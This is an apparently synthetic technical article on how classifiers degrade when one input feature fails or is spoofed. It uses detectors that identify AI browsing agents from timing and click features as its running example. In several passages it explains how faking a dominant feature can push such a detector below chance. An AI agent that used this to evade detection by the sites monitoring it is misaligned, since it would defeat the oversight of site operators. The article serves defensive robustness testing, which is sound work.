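# How a classifier with several input features behaves when one feature fails or is faked

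## Features, faults and what counts as graceful degradation

A classifier is a rule that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A spam filter sorts email into wanted and unwanted, and a diagnostic system sorts patients into ill and well. Most classifiers work from several measurements of the input, or features. They turn these into a number, the score, and compare it with a threshold. In the simplest design, the linear classifier, the score is a weighted sum:

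$$s = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$$

Here $x_j$ is the value of feature $j$, and training on labelled examples sets the weights $w_j$ and the constant $b$. *Learning to classify with missing and corrupted features* (Dekel, Shamir and Xiao, 2009) uses this form with a threshold of zero. The sign of the score gives the class, and its size gives the confidence. With more than two classes, a classifier usually computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score.

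The running example is a classifier that identifies which software is visiting a website. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) built one in *Known By Their Actions*. They had 14 AI models browse Wikipedia and Amazon through the same browser software, logged every session with a small script in the page, and reduced each log to 41 features. Many describe timing, such as the mean gap between events or the wait before the first action. Others describe where on the page the clicks land. One is the share of key presses that are keys like Enter, Tab and the arrows rather than letters. Their best classifier adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. On one set of Wikipedia questions, it scored 79% on macro-F1 (defined below), where random guessing would score about 7%.

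All of that assumes that the features arriving in service mean what they meant in training. Sooner or later one of them won't.

### Five ways for a feature to fail

A fault model is a statement of what happens to the damaged feature. Five cover most cases:

- Missing: no value arrives. The script that logs key presses stops, and the key features go blank.
- Constant: the same value arrives whatever the visitor does. A clock sticks, and every gap between actions comes out identical.
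- Noisy: the true value arrives with random error on top. Network jitter does this to timestamps.
- Shifted: every value moves by the same rule. A software update starts reporting gaps in milliseconds where the classifier expects seconds, and every gap grows a thousandfold.
- Spoofed: someone has chosen the value so that the classifier errs. A program pauses before each click to pass for a slower one.

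Research on physical sensors classifies faults slightly differently. *Tureis* (2026), a paper on smart-home sensors, separates faults that shut a sensor down from faults that leave it delivering wrong data, and notes that a stuck value can lie inside or outside the normal range. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026) groups stuck sensors with missing data because both remove information. That grouping is sensible, but in practice a stuck reading is harder to notice than a missing one because it enters the score like any other number.

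A fault's severity matters as much as its type. In *Reliable Virtual Sensing*, Brandt, Puetz and colleagues (2026) rescale every sensor channel to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then damage one channel at a time in 20 steps of increasing severity. At the top step, a bias fault adds 3 to every reading, a noise fault adds random error with a standard deviation of 3, and a stuck sensor reads 3 throughout.

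Spoofing differs from other faults because the false value can depend on the visitor's true class and on the classifier's weaknesses. Dekel and colleagues observe that a classifier has no chance against an adversary who can alter any number of features, so they cap the total importance of the features under attack. Any claim that a classifier resists spoofing needs to include a similar cap.

### Why "zeroed" is ambiguous

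Experimenters often simulate a missing feature by setting it to zero, but the effect depends on the feature's scale. Dekel and colleagues treat deletion as replacement by 0, which makes sense in a weighted sum because the term $w_jx_j$ vanishes. If the feature has been rescaled to mean 0, zero is also its average value. In raw units, however, a mean gap of zero milliseconds is an extreme reading, since it implies that the visitor acted infinitely fast. A count of zero key presses may be correct, because some visitors never type.

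The number used to fill in a missing value is part of the fault. *TabFSBench* (Cheng, Jia and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of missing features in tabular data, fills numerical gaps with the feature's mean in the training data. It avoids zero on the grounds that zero would introduce an artificial shift of its own. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) identifies AI browsing agents by their typing, scrolling and mouse movements. It records −1 for any behavioural feature it cannot compute, and adds separate yes/no features for whether each kind of interaction took place. Its classifier uses decision trees, which can split off the −1s and handle them separately. In a weighted sum, −1 would count as an ordinary reading slightly below zero.

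A flag that marks a missing value can itself become evidence. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026) trained detectors to tell humans, simple bots and AI agents apart, with a flag for each feature that could be blank. The variance of scrolling speed was blank in all 1,025 of their unmodified agent sessions, because the automation software never produced the wheel events that a physical mouse does. The detector can therefore treat a blank as a sign of an agent. If the site's scroll logger broke, human sessions would also have blanks, and the detector could mistake them for agents.

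### What the surviving features still carry

How much a fault must cost depends on what the other features know. There are three pure cases, and real features mix them.

Two features are redundant when they carry the same information about the class. In the running example, the mean gap between events is almost exactly the session length divided by the number of events. A site that logs all three can lose the mean gap and still calculate it from the other two.

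Complementary features carry separate information. For example, the mean gap might distinguish fast software from slow, while click position distinguishes software that uses the search bar from software that follows links. Without the mean gap, the site can still identify software that uses the search bar, but not which of it is fast.

Some features are informative only in combination. Suppose program A pauses before clicks near the top of the page and clicks quickly lower down, while program B does the reverse, and both have the same overall mix of pauses and click positions. A classifier can tell the programs apart by using both features together, but if it loses either one, it can do no better than guess.

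The last case is the "XOR" problem, which Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, use to show that two individually useless variables can be useful together. Information theory puts all three cases on one scale. *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* (2023) splits the information that features $X_1$ and $X_2$ jointly give about the class $Y$ into four parts:

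$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = R + U_1 + U_2 + S$$

$R$ is the redundant part, $U_1$ and $U_2$ are the parts unique to $X_1$ and $X_2$, and $S$ (for synergy) exists only when both features are present. Losing $X_1$ removes $U_1$ and $S$ and leaves $R + U_2$. This defines the information lost exactly, although estimating the four parts from real data takes some work.

Correlation is a poor guide to whether one feature makes another redundant. Guyon and Elisseeff construct two classes centred at (−1, −1) and (1, 1), with the features varying independently within each class at standard deviation 1. Averaging the two features cuts the noise by a factor of √2, so the second adds information even though both are low for one class and high for the other. In another of their examples, two highly correlated features separate the classes perfectly when used together but much less well individually.

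Redundancy in the data also doesn't guarantee that a particular classifier will keep working when a feature fails. Choudhary and colleagues removed one of their strongest features, the share of clicks that follow a sudden cursor jump, and trained a new detector on the rest. Agent detection stayed at 100% and the overall score fell only from 0.996 to 0.994. They correctly conclude that the features encode the signal redundantly, but this result doesn't show how the original detector would perform if the feature went blank.

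### Measuring the damage

Accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly. For a single class, recall is the share of its members that the classifier labels as that class, and precision is the share of inputs given that label that belong to the class. F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall, so it is high only when both are high. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of F1 over the classes.

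These measures all depend on the threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve avoids this by plotting recall against the false-alarm rate, the share of non-members wrongly flagged, at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a random member of the class scores higher than a random non-member. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. For a site that blocks visitors and can tolerate few false alarms, a single point on the curve, such as recall at a 5% false-alarm rate, is more useful than the AUC.

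A classifier can score perfectly on one metric and still fail completely. One detector that Choudhary and colleagues trained used only a measure of how straight the cursor's path was. It caught every agent because it labelled everything "agent", so its recall was 1.00, but its precision was 0.33, its macro-F1 0.17 and its AUC 0.50.

Faults can also pull the measures apart. Take the two classes from Guyon and Elisseeff's example, equally common, and let feature 1 be the (rescaled) gap between actions and feature 2 the height of the clicks on the page. The classifier averages the two and flags the visitor as program A, the class centred at (1, 1), if the result is above zero. Now damage feature 1, using the sizes from the top step of Brandt and colleagues' scale. The normal distribution gives these results:

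| Fault in feature 1 | Accuracy, old threshold | AUC | Recall at 5% false alarms, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 0.98 | 88% |
| Missing, filled with 0 | 84% | 0.92 | 64% |
| Constant at 3 | 51% | 0.92 | 64% |
| Noisy, standard deviation 3 | 73% | 0.80 | 33% |
| Shifted by 3 | 62% | 0.98 | 88% |
| Spoofed: A always shows −3 | 47% | 0.50 | 1% |

The shift adds 1.5 to every score, so the order of the scores and the AUC stay the same, but accuracy at the old threshold drops by 30 points. In a classifier built from trees, the order can change, because a shift can carry values across some split points and not others. The figures in the last column apply only if someone has noticed the fault and set a new threshold. If nobody has, a threshold chosen for 5% false alarms on intact data produces 68% after the shift.

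A noisy gap does more harm here than a missing one. It still contains some information, but it enters the score at its full original weight, so its noise obscures the signal from the clicks. AUC falls from 0.98 to 0.80, which might look tolerable, but recall at 5% false alarms falls from 88% to 33%.

### Graceful and sudden

TechTarget's *graceful degradation* entry roughly follows the general engineering definition, in which a damaged system keeps working at whatever level its remaining parts can support. *Functional Stability of Software-Hardware Neural Network Implementation The NeuroComp Project* (2025) defines it for neural networks as a gradual fall in performance as the number of failures grows, "without abrupt collapse". Counting failures works well enough for interchangeable parts like neurons, but some features are more useful than others, and losing the best one should reduce performance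 more than losing the worst. For classifiers, graceful degradation is therefore better defined as a loss of performance in proportion to the information lost. Sudden failure means that a limited fault reduces the classifier to chance level or below, or makes it give the same answer for every input.

The table shows one case of graceful degradation and one of ungraceful degradation. Filling the missing gap with 0 leaves 84% accuracy, the best any classifier could do with click height alone. Holding the gap at 3 destroys exactly the same information, but the classifier then labels about 99% of visitors as program A. Click height works as well as before, but the score still depends on the gap value, which it should not use.

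Real systems fail this way too. *When to Act* (2026) tested a model that anticipates a person's next action for an assistive robot. Removing either the hand features or the scene features at test time reduced accuracy to near chance. The paper says the model degrades "predictably", which may be true, but a drop to near chance is not graceful degradation.

Averages can also hide a failure on one channel. Brandt and colleagues' models estimate a quantity instead of choosing a class, so the baseline is a naive rule that always predicts the training mean, not chance level. They record the lowest severity at which any single fault on any single channel makes the model no better than that rule. Every model they tested reached this point under at least one fault, and a model that looks smooth on average can reach it early on its weakest channel. *Calibration-First Cross-Cohort Multimodal Temporal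 Learning for Transferable Asthma-Risk Forecasting* (2026) likewise prefers a curve of performance under different missing inputs to one good result, because the curve can show whether the model relies on a single dominant source.

The cause of a collapse is not clear from the collapse alone. The hand and scene features in *When to Act* might be informative only in combination, in which case no training could have prevented the collapse, or each might have been enough for a model that had learned to use it alone. Telling these cases apart takes two classifiers. The deployed classifier is trained on intact features and then hit by the fault. The retrained baseline is the same kind of classifier trained without the feature, and its score estimates what the remaining features can support. The avoidable loss is the baseline's score minus the deployed classifier's score. In the table, it is zero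 when the gap is missing and filled with 0, and 33 points when the gap is stuck.

*Do More Modalities Always Help?* (2026) tested models trained with images as one of their inputs. When the images were removed after training, these models generally did worse than models trained on a single source from the start. The gap, as the paper measures it, averaged 4.74 F1 points across 27 settings but ranged from 0.08 to 20.29. It tended to be larger in designs that tie the sources closely together.

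## Predicting whether the loss will be gradual or sudden

Losses on the same kind of test range from almost nothing to 20 F1 points. A model small enough to work through by hand gives a first explanation for this range and shows what to check before a feature fails.

Let the label $y$ be +1 for program A and −1 for program B, each equally common. Feature $i$ follows a normal distribution with mean $y \cdot m_i$ and variance 1, and within each class the features vary independently. So $m_i$ is the distance from the feature's midpoint to either class's average, in standard deviations. A single reading $x_i$ favours A over B by a factor whose logarithm is

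$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(x_i-m_i)^2+\tfrac{1}{2}(x_i+m_i)^2 = 2m_ix_i$$

For independent features, these logarithms add, so the best score is the weighted sum $\sum m_ix_i$ with a threshold of zero.

Write $s_i = m_i^2$ for the strength of feature $i$, and $S = \sum s_i$ for the total strength (this $S$ has nothing to do with synergy). When program A visits, the score has mean $S$ and variance $S$. The classifier is right if the score comes out positive, which happens with probability

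$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{S}{\sqrt{S}}\right) = \Phi(\sqrt{S})$$

Here $\Phi(t)$, the normal distribution function, is the chance that a normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1 falls below $t$. It is 50% at $t=0$, 84.1% at $t=1$ and 97.7% at $t=2$. By symmetry, the accuracy is the same for program B. *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2021) treats the general case, where features may be correlated. The best weights are then $\Sigma^{-1}\mu$, where $\mu$ lists the means and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, and the accuracy is $\Phi(\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\mu\|)$.

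Accuracy on intact data depends only on the total strength $S$, so it doesn't show how that strength is spread across the features. For example, two classifiers with $S = 2.5$ both have an accuracy of 94.3% on intact data. The even classifier has five features with a strength of 0.5 each. The concentrated classifier has a timing feature with a strength of 2.0 and four other features with 0.125 each.

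Now damage feature $k$ and leave the weights alone. Suppose the feature keeps a share $r$ of its class signal and its variance becomes $v$. The accuracy is then

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{S - s_k + r s_k}{\sqrt{S - s_k + v s_k}}\right)$$

An intact feature has $r = 1$, one whose value is unrelated to the class has $r = 0$, and one whose value is drawn from the opposite class has $r = -1$. In the concentrated classifier, the damaged feature is timing.

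| Value of the damaged feature | $r$ | $v$ | Even | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 1 | 1 | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| Its midpoint, every time | 0 | 0 | 92.1% | 76.0% |
| Pure noise around the midpoint | 0 | 1 | 89.7% | 62.4% |
| A draw from the opposite class | −1 | 1 | 82.9% | 17.1% |

The midpoint row is also the retrained baseline, because with independent features, a classifier trained without timing would weight the other four in the same proportions as before. The concentrated classifier's 18-point loss is unavoidable, because timing held 80% of the strength and the other features can support only 76.0%. This counts as graceful degradation, though the classifier may still be unusable.

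Noise lowers the even classifier's accuracy by 2.4 points more than the midpoint does, and the concentrated classifier's by 13.6 points more. All of this extra loss is avoidable. Raising the noise's standard deviation to 3 reduces their accuracies to 78.4% and 54.6%. Noise centred on the midpoint can't push either below 50%, however large its standard deviation, because the numerator $S - s_k$ is never negative.

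*Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions* splits the information in this same two-feature model into unique, redundant and synergistic parts. Unique information dominates when one feature has nearly all the strength, and redundancy and synergy both peak when the two are equally strong. If the same points are described by a distance and an angle instead of two coordinates, there is no redundancy. Re-encoding the same measurements can therefore change what information a single fault destroys.

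### When one feature holds more than half

The numerator in the last row of the table is $S - 2s_k$, which is negative, putting accuracy below chance, exactly when $s_k$ exceeds $S/2$. The value of $s_k$ is well above $S/2$ for timing in the concentrated classifier and well below it for every feature in the even classifier.

If $q$ is the feature's share of the total strength, accuracy under the reversed feature is $\Phi((1-2q)\sqrt{S})$, which falls smoothly as $q$ passes one half. The fall is steeper there when $S$ is larger, so better classifiers lose accuracy more abruptly. At $S = 2.5$, moving $q$ from 0.4 to 0.6 takes accuracy from 62% to 38%. At $S = 10$, where clean accuracy is 99.9%, the same move takes it from 74% to 26%.

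An attacker can also fake a value more extreme than a draw from the opposite class. In general, accuracy falls below chance when $(1-r)s_k > S$, so even a feature with a small share of the strength can cause this if its faked value is extreme enough. In the even classifier, where each feature has a fifth of the strength, the faked value would have to be more than four times as far out on the wrong side as a genuine value is on the right side. An even spread therefore gives no protection if the attacker can choose any number. Delgosha and colleagues point out that linear classifiers fail completely against someone who can set even one feature at will.

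They also study the best possible classifier, linear or not, as the number of features $d$ grows. Some of their examples have a sharp threshold at about $d^{\alpha_0}$ altered features, where $\alpha_0$ depends on the set-up. Below the threshold, the harm disappears as $d$ grows, and above it, no classifier does better than a naive rule. In other examples, accuracy declines gradually as more features are altered. Whether the loss is sudden depends on how strength is distributed over the features, as in the small model.

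Real classifiers don't always use the ideal weights. With arbitrary weights $w_i$, feature $i$ contributes $w_im_i$ to the average score, and the condition becomes $w_km_k > \tfrac{1}{2}\sum w_im_i$. A classifier can therefore be concentrated even when the information in its data is spread across features. If one of the five equal features gets four times the weight of the others, which can happen in training, clean accuracy falls from 94.3% to 89.7%. Replacing that feature's value with a draw from the opposite class then lowers accuracy to exactly 50%. Setting it to its midpoint instead raises accuracy from 89.7% to 92.1%, so anyone who tested only for missing values would conclude that the classifier was robust.

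In *Nightmare at Test Time*, Globerson and Roweis (2006) tested the loss of a dominant feature. They generated labels from 20 features, giving one a weight of 5 and the other nineteen −2 each, and trained a standard linear classifier on intact data. They then set the strong feature to zero in a growing share of the test inputs. The error rose with that share but stayed between 20% and 30%. This roughly fits the model, since the strong feature accounted for about a quarter of the total squared weight.

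However, such a curve is smooth partly because overall accuracy is an average. If a fault hits a fraction $p$ of inputs, overall accuracy is a weighted average of the accuracies on clean and damaged inputs, so it changes linearly with $p$. If timing points to the wrong class in one visit in ten, the concentrated classifier's accuracy drops from 94.3% to 86.6%. That looks gradual, but the classifier mislabels about five in six of the affected visits.

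### A bad fill value

The midpoint row assumes that whoever fills in the missing value knows the midpoint. Suppose timing averages 3 in the training data, in units of its standard deviation within a class, and the classifier subtracts 3 before applying the weight of √2. If the logger fails and records 0, the timing term becomes √2 × (0 − 3), or −4.24, on every visit.

In the concentrated classifier, the surviving features contribute +0.5 on average for program A, with a standard deviation of 0.71. Their contribution would have to be more than five standard deviations above average to bring the score back over zero, so the classifier labels practically every visit "B" and its accuracy is 50%. The AUC is still 0.84, and moving the threshold to −4.24 would raise accuracy to 76.0%. The even classifier's accuracy drops to 73.2%, with an AUC of 0.98. If the fill value is off by 1 instead of 3,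 accuracy is 89.6% for the even classifier and 54.7% for the concentrated one.

*Why Not to Use Zero Imputation?* (2019) shows that filling missing inputs with zeros can make a neural network's expected output depend on how many inputs are missing. Two nearly identical cases can then get different outputs because one has more missing inputs.

Fill values go wrong in practice, too. One machine-learning engineer interviewed for *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (2024) had found that the value used for missing features was corrupted. ACM Queue's *The Morning Paper* describes an outage at Google in which a data request began returning the error code −1 for some inputs. Everything looked normal because −1 was a legal value for that feature. The system trained daily on the previous day's data, so it then trained on the error codes.

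Even the training mean can be a bad fill value if the classes are unequal in size. Suppose program A makes one visit in ten, and the concentrated classifier's threshold is adjusted for that. The classifier catches 81% of A's visits while timing works. If timing fails and is filled with the midpoint between the classes, the classifier catches 20%, the best the other features allow when it still picks the likelier class. The training mean is close to program B's average, because B supplies most of the data, so filling with it counts as evidence for B on every visit. The threshold already allows for B being more common, so B's frequency is counted twice, and recall for A drops to about 0.1%. Overall accuracy would barely show this, because nine visits in ten are B's.

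If the model keeps retraining, how fast a feature disappears also matters. *Intelligent Elastic Feature Fading* (2026) tested this in a production system. Zeroing the top 50 sparse features at once cut online performance by 0.83%, while fading them out gradually cut it by 0.37%. After the abrupt removal, the model also needed 7–10 billion additional training samples to recover. These losses are small, but the paper links abrupt removals to several production incidents. A classifier with frozen weights doesn't get this benefit from a slow fade, because it never adapts.

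### A feature that only measures the noise

The dangerous features described so far predict the class well, but a feature can be indispensable even if it doesn't predict the class at all by itself.

Suppose the site records the gap between a page request and the next click. That gap includes the page's loading time, which varies a lot and has nothing to do with which program is visiting. The site records the loading time as well. On a suitable scale, centred on zero:

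$$x_1 = y + z + \text{small noise}, \qquad x_2 = z$$

Let the loading time $z$ have a standard deviation of 3. On its own, $x_2$ has zero correlation with the label and classifies at chance. But $x_1 - x_2$ equals $y$ plus the small noise, so a classifier that uses both features is right almost 100% of the time. If $x_2$ goes missing and the classifier fills in its mean, zero, the score still contains all of $z$, and accuracy falls to $\Phi(1/3)$, about 63%. With a standard deviation of 10, it would fall to 54%.

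Retraining wouldn't help, because 63% is also the best accuracy possible with $x_1$ alone. $x_1$ alone supplies less than a tenth of a bit about the class, and nearly all the rest of the one bit is synergy, information that the features provide only in combination. The drop in accuracy is in proportion to the information lost, but ranking the features by their correlation with the label would have put $x_2$ last.

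Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor variable. In a medical example from *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), a disease may depend on blood pressure and not on age, but normal blood pressure varies with age, so a model needs age to interpret the reading. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyzes a version in which $x_2$ tracks the noise in $x_1$ imperfectly, with correlation $c$. If the noise in $x_1$ has variance 0.8, one of the values plotted in the paper, then $x_1$ alone gives 86.8% accuracy. Adding an $x_2$ with $c = 0.8$ raises that to 96.9%, while one with $c = 0$ adds nothing. The damage from losing a noise reference therefore depends on how closely it tracks the noise.

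Wilming and colleagues study explanations of a classifier's decisions, and they consider an explanation method faulty if it assigns importance to a suppressor. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) raises the same objection to reading weights directly, because weights of 1 and −1 suggest that both features contribute equally, although the second contains only noise. That objection is reasonable for explanations, but the large weight on $x_2$ correctly indicates that a fault in that feature will increase the error. In Wilming and colleagues' formulas, zeroing the suppressor raises the squared error whenever $c$ is not zero, and shuffling its values between inputs raises it by exactly twice as much, since the shuffled values add noise.

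### A label that depends on a product

One feature in the noise-reference case could still predict the label slightly on its own, but neither feature can in the XOR problem. A label that depends on the product of two features is the continuous version of XOR.

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ vary independently and symmetrically around zero, and let $y$ be the sign of $x_1x_2$. A classifier that multiplies the features is always right, but losing either one drops its accuracy straight to 50%. If the lost feature is set to its midpoint, the product is zero for every input, so the classifier always gives its tie-breaking answer. If it is set to any other constant, the output depends only on the sign of the surviving feature and is right half the time. A classifier retrained without the lost feature also reaches only 50%, so none of this loss is avoidable.

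In one simulation in *BioSync* (2026), a paper on combining wearable sensors, the class is the sign of the product of two hidden quantities, one behind the heart-rate signal and one behind the brain-wave signal. *BioSync* notes that joining the inputs in a linear model captures only additive effects, so the model needs explicit product terms. A linear classifier without those terms would perform at chance even with both signals working, so the failure of one would not lower its accuracy.

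Partial dependence on a combination is probably more common than a pure product. Suppose the label is positive only if two independent yes/no features are both "yes", and each is "yes" half the time. Accuracy is 100% with both features and 75% with one, which is no better than always answering "negative". The surviving feature still contains information, with an AUC of 0.83, but it never makes "positive" the likelier answer.

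Some evidence suggests that these distinctions matter in trained models. In *Quantifying & Modeling Multimodal Interactions*, the drop in performance when an input went missing correlated at 0.8 with the unique information the model took from that input. Some inputs with almost no unique information still caused large drops. Among those, the drop correlated with synergy at 0.73 and with redundancy at 0.01. For a smartphone dataset used to predict teenagers' mood from what they typed and the timing of their keystrokes, the paper estimated synergy at 0.40, redundancy at 0.12 and unique information at 0.04. If those estimates hold, a model that uses the data fully would lose most of its information if either source failed, even though neither looks important by itself.

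But models don't always use all the information in the data. In the study, synergy in the predictions averaged 0.21 across ten families of model, while redundancy averaged 0.41. Some classifiers survive the loss of an input because they never learned to use the inputs in combination, which also makes them less accurate when all the inputs are intact.

### Features that share one source

No feature in the even classifier holds more than a fifth of the strength, but this limits the loss from a single fault only if the five features fail separately. If three of them are the mean gap, the variance of the gaps and the wait before the first action, all three come from one clock, and a fault in that clock can affect them all at once.

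If the clock fails, all three features fail together, and their combined strength is 1.5 out of 2.5, or 60%. Setting all three to their midpoints leaves 84.1% accuracy, and separate noise in each leaves 73.6%. If a single random error of variance 1 replaces all three readings, the errors reinforce one another in the sum and accuracy falls to 66.5%. If all three readings come from the opposite class, accuracy is 37.6%. One fault can now affect more than half of the even classifier's total strength, although its weights have not changed. The strength to compare with $S/2$ is therefore the combined strength of all the features that a single fault can affect.

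Reliability engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning that one event or process causes several malfunctions. Jones (2025), in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, states that no amount of redundancy can bring the chance of total failure below the chance of the common cause. Jones estimates that common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures. Suppose each copy of a measurement fails 1% of the time and a tenth of those failures hit every copy at once. A second copy cuts the chance of losing them all from 1% to about 0.11%. A third cuts it only to 0.10%, and further copies barely reduce it. Jones recommends using components built on different technologies, with no shared control, power or location.

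Web timing has this structure. W3C's *High Resolution Time* (2021), a draft standard for browsers, bases timestamps on a shared clock and calls for browsers to coarsen them, by default to steps of 100 microseconds or more. Tor Browser, which tries to make its users hard to identify, rounded time much more coarsely. According to Mozilla's *Reduce precision of time exposed by Javascript (Tor 1517)*, a patch rounded the browser's time readings, including event timestamps, to the nearest 100 or 250 milliseconds. If a site computes twenty timing features from those timestamps, the rounding makes all twenty coarser at once.

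Redundancy between features is therefore easy to overestimate. Session length and event count can be used to recover the mean gap only if the clock works, because a broken clock also corrupts the session length. A clock failure doesn't affect click position or the mix of keys pressed, but both would be lost along with the timing features if the whole logging script stopped.

### What the model leaves out

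The largest omission is correlation between features within a class, because the features' strengths then no longer add. If two features with $m = 1$ each vary independently, accuracy is 92.1%, and setting one to its midpoint lowers it by 8 points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the second feature is nearly a copy of the first, so accuracy starts at 85.4% and losing one lowers it by only about 1 point. Replacing one feature with noise of variance 1, however, lowers accuracy to 76.0% in both cases. A near-duplicate therefore protects well against a missing value but poorly against a wrong one, because the classifier still gives the wrong value half the weight.

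Correlation also makes it possible to fill in a missing feature with a better value than the midpoint. *Robust Prediction when Features are Missing* (Liu, Zachariah and Stoica, 2019) considers linear predictors that minimise the mean squared error. For these, estimating the missing feature from the others by linear regression gives exactly the same predictions as the baseline retrained without that feature, so no retraining is needed. Both methods can make large errors when the missing value is far from its mean, even if their average error is low.

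The model's score is also a straight sum, so it grows without limit as one feature does. A decision tree only compares each value with its split points, so making a reading more extreme changes nothing once it is past the last split. A single extreme value can therefore do only limited damage, and the half-of-total rule doesn't carry over directly to trees. Neural networks built from piecewise-linear units are closer to the linear case. Delgosha and colleagues cite earlier work showing that these networks also fail completely when an attacker can alter a few inputs without limit.

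Finally, predicting the loss is simpler with two classes than with fourteen, because each pair of classes has its own total strength and its own division of that strength among the features. Timing might hold 80% of the strength that separates one pair of AI models and 5% for another pair. If the clock fails, the first pair can become nearly indistinguishable while the second is hardly affected, and macro-F1 over all fourteen classes will fall moderately.

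## Measuring how far a trained classifier depends on each feature

The half-of-total rule requires the strength and weight of every feature, which nobody has for a classifier built from several hundred decision trees. Researchers can still test such a classifier directly by breaking a feature and comparing the results with those of a classifier trained without that feature.

### Three scores

The full test has five steps:

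1. Group the features by raw source. For each feature, note the clock, sensor or script that produces it, and treat everything one fault can reach as a single unit.
2. Choose the fault models. Find out what the data pipeline really delivers when each source fails: a blank, a zero, an error code or the last good value. Include at least one fault that delivers wrong values.
3. Score the deployed classifier on intact data that it didn't see in training. Call this score $A$.
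4. Apply the fault to the same data, leave the weights and the threshold alone, and score the classifier again. This is $B$.
5. Train the retrained baseline without the damaged source, using the same training data and the same tuning effort. Its score on the same test data is $C$.

The total loss then splits in two:

$$A - B = (A - C) + (C - B)$$

$A - C$ is the information lost, at least as far as this kind of classifier can use it, and $C - B$ is the avoidable loss.

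For example, a site might use three features to tell a slow program from a fast one: the mean gap between actions by the browser's clock, the same gap in the server's log, and click height. In the two-class normal model from the previous section, let $m = 1.5$ for each gap and $m = 1$ for click height. The two gaps measure nearly the same thing, so their errors have a correlation of 0.8 within each class, while click height varies independently. The best weights are then about 0.83 for each gap and 1 for click height. If the browser's clock fails, the script records a gap of 0, which is four standard deviations below the midpoint between the classes. In this example, a failed server log also gives 0, equally far below its midpoint.

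| Fault | $A$ | $B$ | $C$ | Information lost | Avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser gap recorded as 0 | 96.9% | 60.1% | 96.4% | 0.5 | 36.3 |
| Browser gap set to its midpoint | 96.9% | 95.8% | 96.4% | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Both gaps set to their midpoints | 96.9% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 12.8 | 0 |
| Both gaps recorded as 0 | 96.9% | 50.0% | 84.1% | 12.8 | 34.1 |

In the top row, the server's log still contains nearly all the information that the browser's clock supplied. The classifier fails because the zero filled in for the missing gap lowers the score, so it labels about 80% of the slow program's visits as the fast program. The simplest fix is a better fill value. Using the midpoint removes almost all of the avoidable loss, and estimating the missing gap from the two remaining features by linear regression removes the rest. If no fill value helps, the site can keep the retrained baseline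 ready and switch to it when the clock fails, or train the classifier from the start to handle missing features.

None of that helps when both gaps are missing and already set to their midpoints. The remaining loss then comes entirely from missing information, so the site must either add another source that distinguishes the programs or accept 84.1%. When both gaps read 0, the site needs a better fill value first, then another source. If both parts of the loss are small, the tester can move on to the next source.

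Small differences between scores may be noise. With 1,000 test visits, an accuracy of 96% has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, as large as the avoidable loss in the second row. Using the same visits for all three scores reduces the error in the differences, and retraining the baseline several times shows how much $C$ varies by chance.

A negative difference can be correct. Friedjungová, Vašata and Jiřina (2019), in *Missing Features Reconstruction and Its Impact on Classification Accuracy*, trained six kinds of classifier on complete data, then replaced single features with estimates made from the other features. Accuracy rose on several datasets. They suspect that the classifiers had overfitted and that the estimates smoothed away some of the detail.

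$C$ is also too low an upper bound when a feature is noisy or shifted, because dropping the feature discards any information it still carries. A shift destroys no information, so a classifier retrained on the shifted values could get back to $A$. In both cases, the tester should train a second baseline with the damaged feature included.

### Permutation importance and SHAP values

Many people use a quicker method, permutation importance, which needs no retraining. They score the classifier on held-out data, shuffle one feature's column so that each visit gets another visit's value, and score the classifier again. The drop in the score, averaged over several shuffles, is the feature's importance.

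In the example, shuffling the browser gap lowers accuracy from 96.9% to 86.5%, an importance of 10.5 points. Shuffling the server gap gives the same figure, and shuffling click height gives 9.0. Each timing feature scores only slightly higher than click height because the two gaps are near-duplicates. If the site had never logged the server gap, the best classifier would put more weight on the browser gap, and shuffling it would lower accuracy by 36.0 points. Adding the server gap therefore cuts the browser gap's measured importance by more than two thirds, although the browser gap itself is unchanged.

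The 10.5-point drop correctly measures the effect of shuffling that one column, but it understates the classifier's dependence on timing because the other gap, left intact, keeps the score from falling further. Shuffling both gaps together, so that each visit receives both values from the same other visit, lowers the score by 37.9 points. That is nearly twice the sum of the two separate importances, and it is the relevant figure if one fault can affect both gaps.

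Shuffling also tests only one kind of fault. The classifier loses 10.5 points when the browser gap is shuffled, 1.1 when it is set to its midpoint and 36.8 when it is recorded as 0. Each figure is a value of $A - B$, which combines the loss due to missing information with the loss that could have been avoided.

SHAP values, named after the game theorist Lloyd Shapley, divide up a single prediction instead. Start from the average score over all visits. Reveal one visitor's features one at a time, work out the expected score after each, and credit each feature with the change it causes. The credit depends on the order, so average over every possible order. With $n$ features in a set $N$, feature $i$ receives

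$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\bigr]$$

Here $v(T)$ is the expected score when only the features in $T$ are known, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those features come before $i$. The values add up to the difference between this visitor's score and the average score. To rank features over a whole dataset, analysts usually average the absolute values for each feature.

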